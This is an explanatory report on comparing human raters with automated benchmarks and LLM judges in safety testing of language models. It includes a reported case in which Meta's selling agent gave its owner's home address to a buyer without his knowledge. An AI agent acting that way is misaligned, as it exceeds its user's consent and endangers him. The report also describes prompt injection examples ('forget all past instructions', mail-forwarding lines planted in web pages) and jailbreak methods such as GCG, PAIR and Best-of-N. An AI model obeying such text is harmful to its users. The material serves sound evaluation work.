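# Human crowd judgement and automated benchmarks in LLM safety evaluation

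## Human raters, automated benchmarks and the failures they look for

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that produces text in response to text. Chatbots and summarising tools run on LLMs, as do agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a table. Safety evaluation is the attempt to find out how often, and in what circumstances, these systems produce output that could hurt someone. The two main methods are human judgement and automated benchmarks. People can read outputs and mark the bad ones, or write inputs designed to produce bad outputs. An automated benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring procedure that needs no person at run time, which usually makes it faster and cheaper. Whether people still add anything once a benchmark exists depends on the type of failure, how many false alarms they raise,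 and how much their time costs.

Much of this testing concerns hallucination, prompt injection and privacy leakage, and government guidance now covers all three. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued voluntary guidelines for companies that build applications on LLMs. Its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) covers five risks: hallucination and inaccuracy, data leakage, vulnerability to adversarial prompts (which includes prompt injection), bias in decision making, and undesirable content. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*, the guide to the accompanying test software, lists only four, omitting bias and replacing data leakage with "data disclosure". IMDA drew on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real applications. It sets no universal passing mark, so a company should set its own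 before testing. The company should also read the individual failures, since even an application that scores 99% can fail in dangerous ways. In October 2026, IMDA added a separate kit for agents. Testers use it to check whether an agent reached the right outcome, which tools it used, what information it accessed and whether it kept to its permissions, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026).

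### The three failures

A model hallucinates when its output contradicts the source it should be working from (an intrinsic hallucination) or asserts something that no source supports (an extrinsic one). *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of each. If an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary saying the regulator rejected it is an intrinsic hallucination. A statement that hunters wiped out the "Parisian Tiger" in 1885 is extrinsic, because no such animal existed.

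Definitions of hallucination differ on statements that are true but absent from the source. Suppose the summary correctly names the vaccine's manufacturer, which the article does not mention. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, would count this as an extrinsic hallucination because a reader cannot verify it against the article. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) separates faithfulness, meaning consistency with the source, from factuality, meaning correspondence with the world, and the manufacturer's name is not a factuality failure. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper, also treats hallucination and low factuality as different problems and faults earlier surveys for merging them. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition shapes what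 a benchmark measures. The choice also affects comparisons with people, because if raters judge by truth and the benchmark judges by the source document, they will disagree about the manufacturer without either being wrong.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker tries to pass off text as an instruction to the model. This is possible because an LLM receives both its instructions and the material it is to work on as text. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction in. One of IMDA's examples tells a bank's assistant to forget all past instructions and then requests a client's credit card number. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the instruction in something the model will read later, such as a web page, an email or an uploaded file. For example, an innocent user might request a summary of a web page containing a line that tells the assistant to forward the user's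 mail. IMDA would have testers record whether each attack displaced the original instructions or safety rules, and whether the attacker got what they wanted. Raters need to know beforehand whether an attack counts as successful if the model agrees to hand over a card number but supplies a wrong one.

Privacy leakage has two origins. A model may have memorised part of its training data, which a tester can check by supplying the opening of a record word for word and seeing whether the model completes it. Or the model may give the wrong party information from its working context that the application has good reason to hold. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports a case of the second kind. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, asked Meta's agent Muse to sell a keyboard online. By Robb's account, the agent accepted an offer, gave the buyer his home address and,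 when the buyer turned up late at night, sent a message saying Robb was there, all without his knowledge.

Sellers often give buyers their addresses, so the address alone does not make this a leak. It is a leak because Robb did not consent. Contextual integrity is the view that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of its setting. IMDA reasons similarly when it allows a banking chatbot to give a service representative a customer's account number but not their home address. A program that searches outputs for addresses cannot distinguish proper disclosures from improper ones, because both contain an address.

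The failures also overlap. The request for the client's credit card number is a prompt injection whose goal is a privacy leak, so a study that counts both kinds of failure needs a rule for classifying it.

### Inside an automated benchmark

A benchmark consists of items and a scorer. An item is an input plus the reference answer, source document or written criterion that the scorer needs to mark the response. IMDA splits the scorer into the metric (the quantity reported, such as the percentage of correct answers) and the evaluator (the tool that does the marking). In IMDA's usage, people can also do the marking. Such a test is human labelling on a fixed set of items, so its results belong on the human side of a comparison.

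The simplest scorers are exact checks, in which a rule compares the output with the reference answer or searches it for a pattern such as a card number. They cost almost nothing to run and return the same result every time, but they handle variation poorly. A rule that accepts only "sofa" will reject "couch", and a pattern for unbroken digits will miss a card number written with hyphens. Exact checks work best when the tester has planted the text they search for. For example, an invented phrase hidden in a customer database, known as a canary, should appear in an output only if the system has leaked it.

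Classifiers learn from labelled examples and return a score, for instance the probability that a message is an attack. The tester then picks a threshold above which a message is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages, so a classifier's error rate depends on the threshold chosen. Classifiers may also do poorly on material unlike their training examples.

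An LLM judge is a language model instructed or trained to label another model's outputs. The tester gives it the output, the criteria and often the source document. It can handle paraphrase and can be used for questions that pattern matching can't answer, such as whether a reply reveals a sensitive event in someone's life. IMDA also notes that verdicts can differ from run to run, longer outputs tend to get better marks, and the judge may have the same flaw it is testing for.

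Scorers can't detect a failure that no test item triggers. Benchmarks cover the failures their designers foresaw, and even large ones miss rare failures. IMDA estimates that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts per risk category, but this is too low. If each prompt independently has a 0.01% chance of triggering the failure, there is about a 37% chance that all 10,000 will miss it ($0.9999^{10000} \approx 0.37$), and 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. These limits are a large part of the case for having people deliberately search for failures.

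### Labelling outputs and writing inputs

"Humans detect more" can mean two things, because people do two jobs in safety evaluation. Raters label a model's outputs, and red-teamers write inputs meant to make the model fail. Raters may be crowd raters, who are recruited in large numbers without specialist training, or expert raters, who work in the relevant field.

A claim that human raters find more failures than an automated scorer means that both judged the same outputs and the raters caught a larger share of the failures. This can be checked against reference labels, which the study treats as correct. A claim that red-teamers find more failures than a benchmark means that human-written inputs provoked more failures than the benchmark's items did. The two sets of inputs produce different outputs, and the model's total number of possible failures is unknown, so no one can compute the share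 that each method found. Studies usually report the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, scenarios or attackers. The rate means little unless the study states which denominator it used. A red-teamer who is very good at provoking failures may still be careless when labelling them.

Real projects combine writing test inputs with judging outputs. In one of IMDA's case studies, the testing company Advai examined CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that checks WhatsApp messages for scams and falsehoods. Advai ran 300 prompts from one public benchmark, 100 from another and more from other public sets, and added 386 adversarial prompts written by people. Classifiers, an LLM judge and expert reviewers then assessed the outputs. IMDA concludes that tests specific to the service were essential for finding weaknesses that general benchmarks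 could not reveal. This finding concerns the writing of inputs, and its size is unclear because the case study gives no success rate for each set of prompts. Writing inputs can also be partly automated. For another company's customer service chatbots, people supplied 68 seed questions and an LLM turned them into 680 adversarial prompts. At Changi Airport, a tool both wrote the attacks on a chatbot and scored the replies with an LLM judge.

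Researchers used to pay crowd workers for labelling through platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) collects the statements with which researchers justified the move to LLM judges. One team proposed GPT-4 "as a surrogate for humans", another suggested that ChatGPT might already be better than a crowd, and a third found GPT-4 cheaper. Early studies validated the new judges by correlating their scores with human labels in existing datasets. Following from this, IMDA now recommends that the judge label everything and human experts check a smaller sample to see whether it is working. This check depends heavily on the sample. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how three later papers used SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries, to test LLM judges on fluency. The original raters had a definition and a five-point scale.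 None of the three papers used the original scale alone. One gave its judge no definition, another wrote its own, and the third mixed the original definition with a confused one.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Take 1,000 outputs of which 100 are true failures according to the reference labels. "Positive" means that a failure is present or flagged. A judge labels all of them:

| | True failure | Acceptable output | Total |
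|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the judge flags, 80/100 or 80%. Specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it leaves alone, 855/900 or 95%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are true failures, 80/125 or 64%. Sensitivity means nothing by itself, since a rater who flags every output scores 100% on it and has a specificity of zero. (In its guidance on hallucination IMDA uses "precision" for the share of an answer's claims that are accurate. There the positive case is a correct claim, so the figure has to be subtracted from one to give a failure rate.)

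Precision depends on how common failures are. Write $Se$ for sensitivity, $Sp$ for specificity and $\pi$ for the proportion of outputs that are true failures. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{Se\,\pi}{Se\,\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi)}$$

With the same judge, and assuming that its sensitivity and specificity hold steady, the results are:

| True failures among outputs | Precision | Flagged outputs to read per true failure found |
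|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 14% | 7.2 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 63 |

The judge's 5% error rate stays the same from one row to the next, but it applies to more acceptable outputs. A test set in which half the outputs are failures will therefore make the judge look much better than it would in use, where most outputs are acceptable.

By the same arithmetic, a human rater who catches only 70% of failures but wrongly flags just 1 in 200 acceptable outputs would have a precision of 59% at a 1% failure rate, compared with the judge's 14%. Such a rater would miss more failures than the judge but would still be useful if false alarms take a lot of work to check. The order of review also matters. In 10,000 outputs with 100 failures, the judge raises 495 false alarms and misses 20 failures. People who review only the flagged outputs can clear the false alarms but can't catch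 the failures the judge missed.

### The same answer and the right answer

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, whether the repeat comes from the same rater on another day, a second rater, or an LLM judge on another run. It is valid if that answer is right. Chehbouni and colleagues attribute unreliability to random error and invalidity to systematic error. For example, a judge that passes any answer containing a citation, whether or not the cited work exists, would give the same verdicts every time but be useless for finding hallucinations. A crowd can fail in the same way if the same plausible reference fools every rater. Measures of agreement between raters, such as Cohen's kappa, are therefore primarily evidence of reliability.

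*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges respond to the right changes in scientific claims. Some edits altered only the wording and should have left the verdict alone. Others altered whether the claim overreached its evidence, for example by turning a method that may help in one river basin into one that helps in all basins, and should have changed the verdict. Human annotators decided whether each of these edits made the claim overreach more or less. Across seven LLM judges and four domains, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the wording edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. The paper compares a judge that passes only the first test to a thermometer stuck at one reading. Overclaiming is closely related to hallucination, but the experiment provides no evidence about injection or leakage.

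Papers do not use "reliability" consistently. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, count agreement with human assessments as part of reliability, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats validity as one of reliability's four components. When a paper calls its judge reliable, the reader has to check what the authors measured.

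Agreement with human labels does not show that a judge is valid either, because a judge could often match those labels without assessing what the answers claim. Chen and colleagues also built predictors that use only surface features of the text. Given pairs of answers from five public label sets, these predictors matched 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used comparison of chatbot answers.

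## Designing a fair comparison

A company that compares its existing benchmark with people may be thinking of replacing the benchmark, in which case it needs to know whether people do the job better. If it is instead thinking of hiring people to work alongside the benchmark, it needs to know how many more failures the two would find together and how many more false alarms they would raise. A crowd that does worse than the benchmark overall may still be worth hiring if it catches failures that the benchmark misses.

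Researchers can compare a crowd with an automated benchmark by having both label the same outputs and measuring the sensitivity and specificity of each. To measure what the crowd adds, they compare the benchmark alone with the benchmark and crowd combined, which requires a rule for combining labels. Counting an output as a failure when either flags it cannot lower sensitivity or the number of false alarms, while requiring both to flag it cannot raise them. Finding more failures under the "either" rule is therefore weak evidence that the crowd is worth adding. Researchers also need to show that the extra failures justify the extra false alarms and labour, and to consider whether the same money spent on something else would have found more.

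To compare red-teamers with a benchmark, researchers run the human-written inputs and the benchmark's items against the same version of the model, with the same number of attempts for each. One panel then labels all the outputs without knowing where the inputs came from. Besides comparing attack success rates, the researchers should count distinct weaknesses, since fifty rewordings of one successful attack expose only one weakness.

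### Keeping the two sides equal

Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so researchers should generate each output once, save it, and give the saved text to both the benchmark's scorer and the crowd. The scorer and the crowd also need to see the same material in the same form. This did not happen in some studies using SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries. The original raters compared five summaries side by side, but Chehbouni and colleagues found later studies in which LLM judges scored summaries one at a time or in pairs.

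Raters should not know how the benchmark or the other raters labelled an output, because a rater who knows that a judge has flagged something will look harder for a fault. The benchmark's developers must likewise settle the judge's instructions and threshold before they see any reference labels, or they can tune the judge to match them.

Medical researchers face the same problems when they compare diagnostic tests. In *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020*, Yang, Whiting and colleagues (2020) presented QUADAS-C, a tool for judging whether such a comparison is biased. It covers the choice of patients, the tests, the standard for the true diagnosis, and the flow and timing of the study. *Detection of oral potentially malignant disorders and oral cancer with white light*, a review that applied QUADAS-C, notes that researchers can also use it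 to avoid bias when designing a study. Many medical studies still fall short. *Diagnostic accuracy of non-invasive modalities for laryngotracheal stenosis* found that, of 14 studies of tests for a narrowed airway, ten did not report whether the people interpreting the test were blind to the true diagnosis, and seven did not set a threshold beforehand.

An independent reference panel must decide which outputs are failures, labelling them without seeing the crowd's or the automated benchmark's labels. Who should sit on the panel, and how to recruit the crowd, depends on the failure being tested. Existing benchmarks rarely supply a suitable reference. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that the labels treated as correct typically come from an automated labeller or an LLM judge. Those labels cannot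 establish whether an LLM judge or people are more accurate.

A fair comparison also has to account for cost. Automated testing is cheap per item but not free. The full evaluation in *aiXamine* (2026), an automated test suite for safety, security and privacy, took more than 2,000 hours on specialised processors. Suppose an LLM judge costs \$20 to run and a crowd costs \$600. Comparing the judge alone with the judge plus the crowd would compare \$20 of testing with \$620. It would be fairer to compare adding the crowd with spending the same \$600 on another improvement, such as a second judge, more test items or a few hours of an expert's time.

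Researchers should write down their analysis plan before seeing the results. Under *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, evaluators describe what would count as success, including the metrics and the uncertainty of the estimates, and justify their choice of method. For a comparison with a crowd, the plan should say how to combine several raters' labels into one, which version of the judge to use, and how large a rise in false alarms would be acceptable. It should also say whether some failures count more than others. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of severity, so by default a serious failure, such as leaking a medical record, will usually count the same as a minor one, such as leaking a nickname.

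### A worked example

In an invented example, a benchmark's LLM judge and a crowd label the same 400 outputs. The crowd's label is the majority vote of three raters. An independent panel finds that 80 of the outputs are true failures and the other 320 are acceptable.

| Who flagged the output | True failures | Acceptable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 44 | 4 |
| Benchmark only | 8 | 12 |
| Crowd only | 16 | 28 |
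| Neither | 12 | 276 |
| Total | 80 | 320 |

The benchmark catches 52 failures and the crowd 60. Together they catch 68. The three measures come out as follows:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark alone | 65% | 95% | 76% |
| Crowd alone | 75% | 90% | 65% |
| Flagged by either | 85% | 86% | 61% |
| Flagged by both | 55% | 99% | 92% |

Is the crowd better at catching failures, or was it lucky with these 80? McNemar's test answers this by looking only at the failures that one side caught and the other missed. The 44 failures that both caught, and the 12 that both missed, give no reason to prefer either side. That leaves 24, of which the benchmark caught 8 and the crowd 16. If the two were equally sensitive, each of the 24 would be like the toss of a fair coin. The exact form of the test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction:

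$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{8}\binom{24}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{24} \approx 0.15$$

The crowd's ten-point lead over the benchmark in catching failures is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The 95% confidence interval for that lead runs from roughly −2 to +22 points, so the study has not shown that the two methods are equal either. A larger sample might show whether they differ.

The false alarms give a clearer result. Among the acceptable outputs, the benchmark alone flagged 12 and the crowd alone flagged 28, and the same test gives a p-value of about 0.02. This study would be fairly good evidence that the crowd raises more false alarms, and weak evidence that it catches more failures. A researcher who chose the main measure after seeing both results could support either conclusion, which is a good reason to name it in the plan. The test also assumes that the outputs are independent,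 which ten replies to each of 40 prompts would not be.

McNemar's test doesn't help in deciding whether to add the crowd to the benchmark. Under the "either" rule, the combination can't miss a failure that the benchmark caught, so the test can only favour it. The decision depends on how much extra checking is needed to find each additional failure. Adding the crowd raises sensitivity from 65% to 85% and lowers precision from 76% to 61%. It adds 44 flags, of which 16 are true failures and 28 are false alarms. Someone checking those flags would read 2.75 outputs for every additional failure, compared with 1.3 per failure for the benchmark alone. The extra reading is well worthwhile if the failures are leaked home addresses, but perhaps not if they are wrong publication dates.

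The crowd could have caught some of the extra failures just by flagging more outputs at random. The benchmark left 332 outputs unflagged, including 28 failures, so picking 44 of them at random would catch about four. The crowd caught 16, which is much better than chance. A harder test is to lower the judge's threshold until it flags 112 outputs, the same number as the benchmark and crowd combined. If the judge then catches 68 failures, the company could have got the same result by changing a setting, without paying for the crowd.

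### Contestant and referee

The first studies of LLM judges treated human labels as the truth. This makes sense if the only aim is to imitate the raters, but not if the aim is to find out how accurate the raters are. Suppose the worked example used the crowd's labels as the reference instead of the panel's. The crowd would then score 100% on every measure. It flagged 92 outputs in all, and the benchmark flagged 48 of those, so the benchmark's sensitivity would drop from 65% to 52%. Its misses would now include 28 acceptable outputs, and the eight true failures that it alone caught would count as false alarms.

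A similar problem can arise if researchers save money by sending the panel only the outputs on which the benchmark and the crowd disagree. The panel would never see the 12 failures that both missed, or the four acceptable outputs that both flagged. The study would record 72 failures, with the benchmark catching 78% of them and the crowd 89%. Together they would appear to catch 100%, whatever the true figure, because the study would not count any failure that both missed.

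Human labels can also be poor for reasons unrelated to the contest. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work showing that researchers have often given annotators vague instructions, or no definition of the quality they were rating. When labels are very uncertain, a judge's correlation with them may look better than it should. An independent panel needs clear instructions as much as a crowd does.

### Judges that performed like a coin toss

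*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 preprint, contains one of the larger sets of human labels for checking LLM judges. It concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request, so its findings don't transfer directly to hallucination, prompt injection or leakage. Its main claim is that judges that did well in their original tests do little better than chance when someone is attacking the model.

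The researchers drew 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a standard set of 400, and put them to four open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They used five attack methods. In direct prompting, they repeatedly made the request as written. GCG adds a string of characters, found by automated search, that pushes the model towards agreeing. A variant, GCG-REINFORCE, guides the search with a judge's scores. In PAIR, another LLM keeps rewriting the prompt. Best-of-N makes small random changes to the prompt and tries again, up to 10,000 times.

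The researchers labelled 2,370 of the resulting outputs themselves, and workers hired through the labelling company Labelbox labelled another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. (One passage gives 6,442, apparently in error.) The Labelbox workers first had to pass a ten-question quiz. The researchers then reviewed 90 of their labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the output was harmful. Labellers used a scale from 1, an explicit refusal, to 5, full compliance, and scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful. They rated the model's willingness to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful.

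The study compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. It looked for three reasons why a judge might do worse than in its original tests. Attacks can produce garbled text unlike the judge's training examples (attack shift). Different models write in different styles (model shift). Some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, may be harder to recognise than others (data shift).

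The main test used 2,746 outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every pairing of model and attack, so that guessing would score 50%. Many results were close to 50%. On direct prompts, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for the smaller Llama model and 58% for the larger Gemma model. Average accuracy across the judges was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a caption. Changing the judges' thresholds did not solve the problem. The paper measures performance across thresholds with AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful output a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For JailJudge on the Llama model, AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

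Using several judges did not solve the problem either. The researchers scored agreement among four judges from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous verdict, with a three-to-one split scoring about 0.19. On several of the harmful requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but disagreed with the human labels. The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. When three judges were all wrong about an output, the fourth judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%, whereas it would have stayed near 50% if their errors had been unrelated.

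These errors distort attack success rates. An attack usually counts as successful if the judge flags any one of its outputs, so more tries mean more chances of a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, an attacker with 10,000 tries will almost certainly be credited with a success, even against a model that never complied. In the paper's main illustration, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, and the lowest afterwards.

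### Labelling only the flagged outputs

Before any labelling, the researchers ran a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, over all the attack outputs and kept only those it flagged as harmful, so the 6,642 outputs were not a random selection. Medical researchers call this partial verification, where only patients who test positive are then checked for the true diagnosis.

This design can measure StrongREJECT's precision, which looks poor. Going by the paper's counts, people considered only 22% of the flagged outputs harmful. The paper swaps the percentages, reporting 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The counts are probably right, because the paper also says that the number of outputs fell as the harm rating rose. The design can't measure StrongREJECT's sensitivity because nobody looked at the outputs it passed, so it may have missed very few harmful outputs or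 thousands.

Suppose the panel in the worked example had labelled only the 68 outputs that the benchmark flagged. It would find 52 failures and 16 acceptable outputs. The benchmark would appear to have caught every failure, because any it missed would be absent from the data. The crowd's sensitivity would rise from 75% to 85%, since failures that the benchmark catches tend to be obvious to people too. Its specificity would fall from 90% to 75%, because the only acceptable outputs left in the sample would be those the benchmark had wrongly flagged, which people also tend to misjudge.

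*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested its judges on a sample of this kind. The sample had few of the plain refusals that make up most attack outputs and that any judge should recognise. It had many harmless replies that StrongREJECT had scored as harmful, and similar judges may well make the same mistake. The near-chance accuracy applies to these difficult cases, and accuracy over all the outputs would almost certainly be higher. Some of the disagreement may also be about definitions, since the labellers counted partial compliance with heavy caveats as harmful and a judge could reasonably draw the line elsewhere. All four judges date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about judges built on late-2026 models.

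The researchers used the filter because labelling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget and revealed few errors. Flagged outputs are also the right ones to examine when checking whether reported jailbreaks are real. The study gives good reason to have a person check a flagged jailbreak before counting it, but it does not support the paper's broader statement that judges do only slightly better than a coin toss in adversarial safety evaluations.

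The researchers also propose an easier benchmark of the 41 requests the judges handled best, on which average accuracy was 70%. That figure is probably optimistic because they chose the requests by looking at the judges' results. Dropping the difficult requests also does not make the judges better at recognising the harms involved.

Evaluators can correct for partial verification by also labelling a random sample of the unflagged outputs, without labelling all of them. In the worked example, the panel could check all 68 flagged outputs and a random quarter of the other 332. It would expect to find about seven failures in that quarter. Multiplying by four gives an estimate of 28 missed failures, which is the correct number. The estimate would be far better than assuming there were none, but it would be rough, especially where missed failures are very rare.

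*PrivacyBench* (2025), a test of whether personalised assistants reveal users' secrets, avoided the problem by checking its LLM judge on randomly sampled conversations. One human evaluator read 100 of them and agreed with the judge on 93. The judge sometimes flagged hints, although the definition of a leak required the assistant to reveal a secret completely and explicitly. With only one evaluator, the check cannot show how many of the seven disagreements were the human's mistakes. The 93% agreement also does not show that the judge detects most leaks. If only ten conversations had contained leaks, a judge could have missed seven of them and scored the same.

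### NIST's pilot with scripts, attackers and ordinary users

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried combining people with scripted tests in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to NIST's report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) set out three levels of testing. Model testing checks that an application can do what its developer claims, red teaming stress-tests it, and field testing examines how people use it under normal conditions.

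The applications were chatbots for three everyday tasks. A TV guide had to avoid spoilers, which represented private or otherwise privileged information. A travel planner had to avoid confident falsehoods, such as driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. A meal planner, which had to respect users' diets, represented the risks of personalisation. NIST (2025) counted both releasing prohibited content and withholding permitted content as guardrail violations, so a TV guide also failed if it refused to name an actor's other shows.

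Model testing used three to eight fixed prompts per task. Red-teamers tried to break the guardrails however they liked. They came from a public event that enrolled 457 people and was open to any adult living in the United States (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*). Field testers used the chatbots to plan a trip or a meal, or to read about a show. Seven annotators labelled 508 conversations from the three levels of testing, and the red-teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires.

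*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST turned the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. It gives results for three applications, based on 196 annotated sessions and the impressions of 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers. The table shows the overall score at each level, with the annotators' score for guardrail violations in brackets.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
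|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 (3.00) | 2.88 (3.87) | 2.36 (3.42) |
| TV guide | 2.29 (5.00) | 3.55 (5.40) | 4.29 (3.26) |
| Meal planner | 6.30 (5.33) | 3.39 (4.24) | 2.80 (2.50) |

For the travel planner and the TV guide, the scripted prompts gave the lowest overall risk scores, as one would expect if people find problems that scripts miss. But the overall scores for red teaming and field testing also include the testers' own impressions and extra annotator questions about matters such as irrelevant information. The guardrail scores are more comparable, because annotators answered the guardrail question at every level of testing. On that question, red teaming still produced higher risk scores than the scripts for both applications, though by less than one point each time. Ordinary use of the TV guide in field testing produced a lower score than the scripts.

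The pattern reversed for the meal planner, where the scripts gave the worst score on both measures. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, that the model may perform poorly on single automated prompts, or that the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. They also note that the high scores came from small samples. Since they give no margins of error, any of the differences in the table could be partly due to chance.

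People produced every score in ARIA, including those for the scripted prompts. Its three levels differ in where the inputs came from, and it was not designed to compare human with automated scoring. A fair comparison of inputs would have required equal numbers of attempts and the same scoring questions at each level. The questionnaire also asked red-teamers how many of their own attacks had succeeded, so they were judging their own work. NIST's annotators had no stake in the attacks and were better placed to judge them, but in one set of guardrail labels they recorded 185 violations, 445 non-violations and 111 cases they could not determine. A study that dropped such cases without saying so could shift its failure rate considerably. In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with a manual for planning evaluations of this type.

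### The comparison that is still missing

Two literature searches found no study that compares a benchmark alone with a benchmark plus a crowd on all three of hallucination, prompt injection and privacy leakage. The more recent search, in December 2026, was a single query of the preprint server arXiv for papers posted since June 2025, so it could have missed studies published elsewhere or described in other terms. The evidence therefore has to come from separate work on each failure, with different models, raters and definitions.

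The closest matches were large automated suites, including *aiXamine* and *SSP-Bench* (2026). *SSP-Bench* uses an LLM judge to detect hallucination by comparing answers with known correct ones, and checks for privacy leaks mainly by searching for planted personal details. To test the hallucination judge, the researchers ran a second LLM judge over the same responses. The two judges' results across models had a correlation of 0.91, which is evidence that the ranking of the models is reliable, but not that it is valid.

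## Setting the standard and choosing the raters

Before anyone can count misses and false alarms, someone has to decide which labels are right. A reference label can rest on a checkable fact, a written policy, or a social norm. That basis determines who is qualified to give the label and what it means when two raters disagree.

### Facts, policies and norms

Hallucination is mostly a matter of fact. The panel compares each claim in an output with the source document, or with the world, and anyone with enough time, evidence and background knowledge should reach the same answer. Whether a prompt injection succeeded is usually a matter of fact too, because it depends on what the system did. If an attack tells an assistant to forward the user's mail, the mail server's log shows whether the mail went out, so human labels add nothing. A crowd reading the assistant's replies would be less reliable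 than the log, because an assistant can forward the mail without mentioning it.

Facts don't settle every case, so a written policy has to specify, for example, whether a true statement missing from the source counts as a hallucination, or whether a made-up card number counts as a successful attack. Raters then have to apply the policy, including any parts they think are wrong. LLM judges can fail at this too. Researchers at Caltech tested nine models on five datasets with different definitions of toxic or offensive language, and they warn that the definition of toxicity a model has learned may not match the one a researcher wants to use.

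What counts as a privacy leak depends mostly on social norms. Whether a selling agent should give a buyer its owner's home address depends on what people expect of such a sale, which we learn by asking them. An automated privacy benchmark with labels of this kind relies on opinions that somebody collected earlier. QCRI's *ConfAIDE*, a test page from a computing research institute in Qatar, describes a benchmark that scores models by how closely their ratings of 196 scenarios track people's privacy expectations. There are exceptions. Whether a model has reproduced a record from its training data is a question of fact, and a bank may have a policy on what its chatbot can tell staff.

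### The same request in two settings

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested how far people's labels depend on context. The researchers took 450 harmful-looking requests, covering 45 categories of harm, from an existing dataset, SORRY-Bench. For each request, they wrote one context meant to make it safe to answer and another meant to make it unsafe. A question about picking locks, for instance, may be safe to answer on a training site for locksmiths but unsafe in a chat where the user has just mentioned that the neighbours are away. They described each context in the terms of contextual integrity, which normally include who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns and under what conditions it is shared.

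About 21 crowd raters labelled each of the 900 pairings as safe or unsafe. The researchers chose this number by power analysis, a calculation of how much data a study needs to detect a real difference. Most safety datasets use far fewer raters, so the label on a close question depends on which raters happen to be chosen. If 60% of all potential raters would call a request safe, a majority of three raters will call it safe only 65% of the time, compared with about 83% for a majority of 21.

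The context had a statistically significant effect on the labels (p < 0.0001). With nearly 19,000 votes, however, even a gap of about three percentage points would pass the test, so the p-value is a poor guide to the size of the effect. The results by category are more informative. *Useless but Safe?* (2026), which reused the data, dropped only four of the 45 categories. In three of them (evading law enforcement, explicit non-sexual content and promoting stereotypes), the labels did not shift significantly between contexts. In the fourth, child-related crimes, every request counts as unsafe whatever the context. According to the notes in BriansIDP's *CASE-Bench* repository, which holds the project's data, this rule follows SORRY-Bench, so the label for that category is closer to a written policy than to a vote.

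LLM judges that see the context agree with the crowd fairly often. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page compares seven of them with the crowd's majority label, and agreement ranges from 78% for GPT-4o to 89% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge that ignored the context would give both versions of a request the same label, so it would be wrong about one of them whenever the majority label differed between the two. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and current judges may do better. The requests concern harmful help rather than disclosures, so the results are only indirect evidence about privacy leaks.

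### When raters disagree

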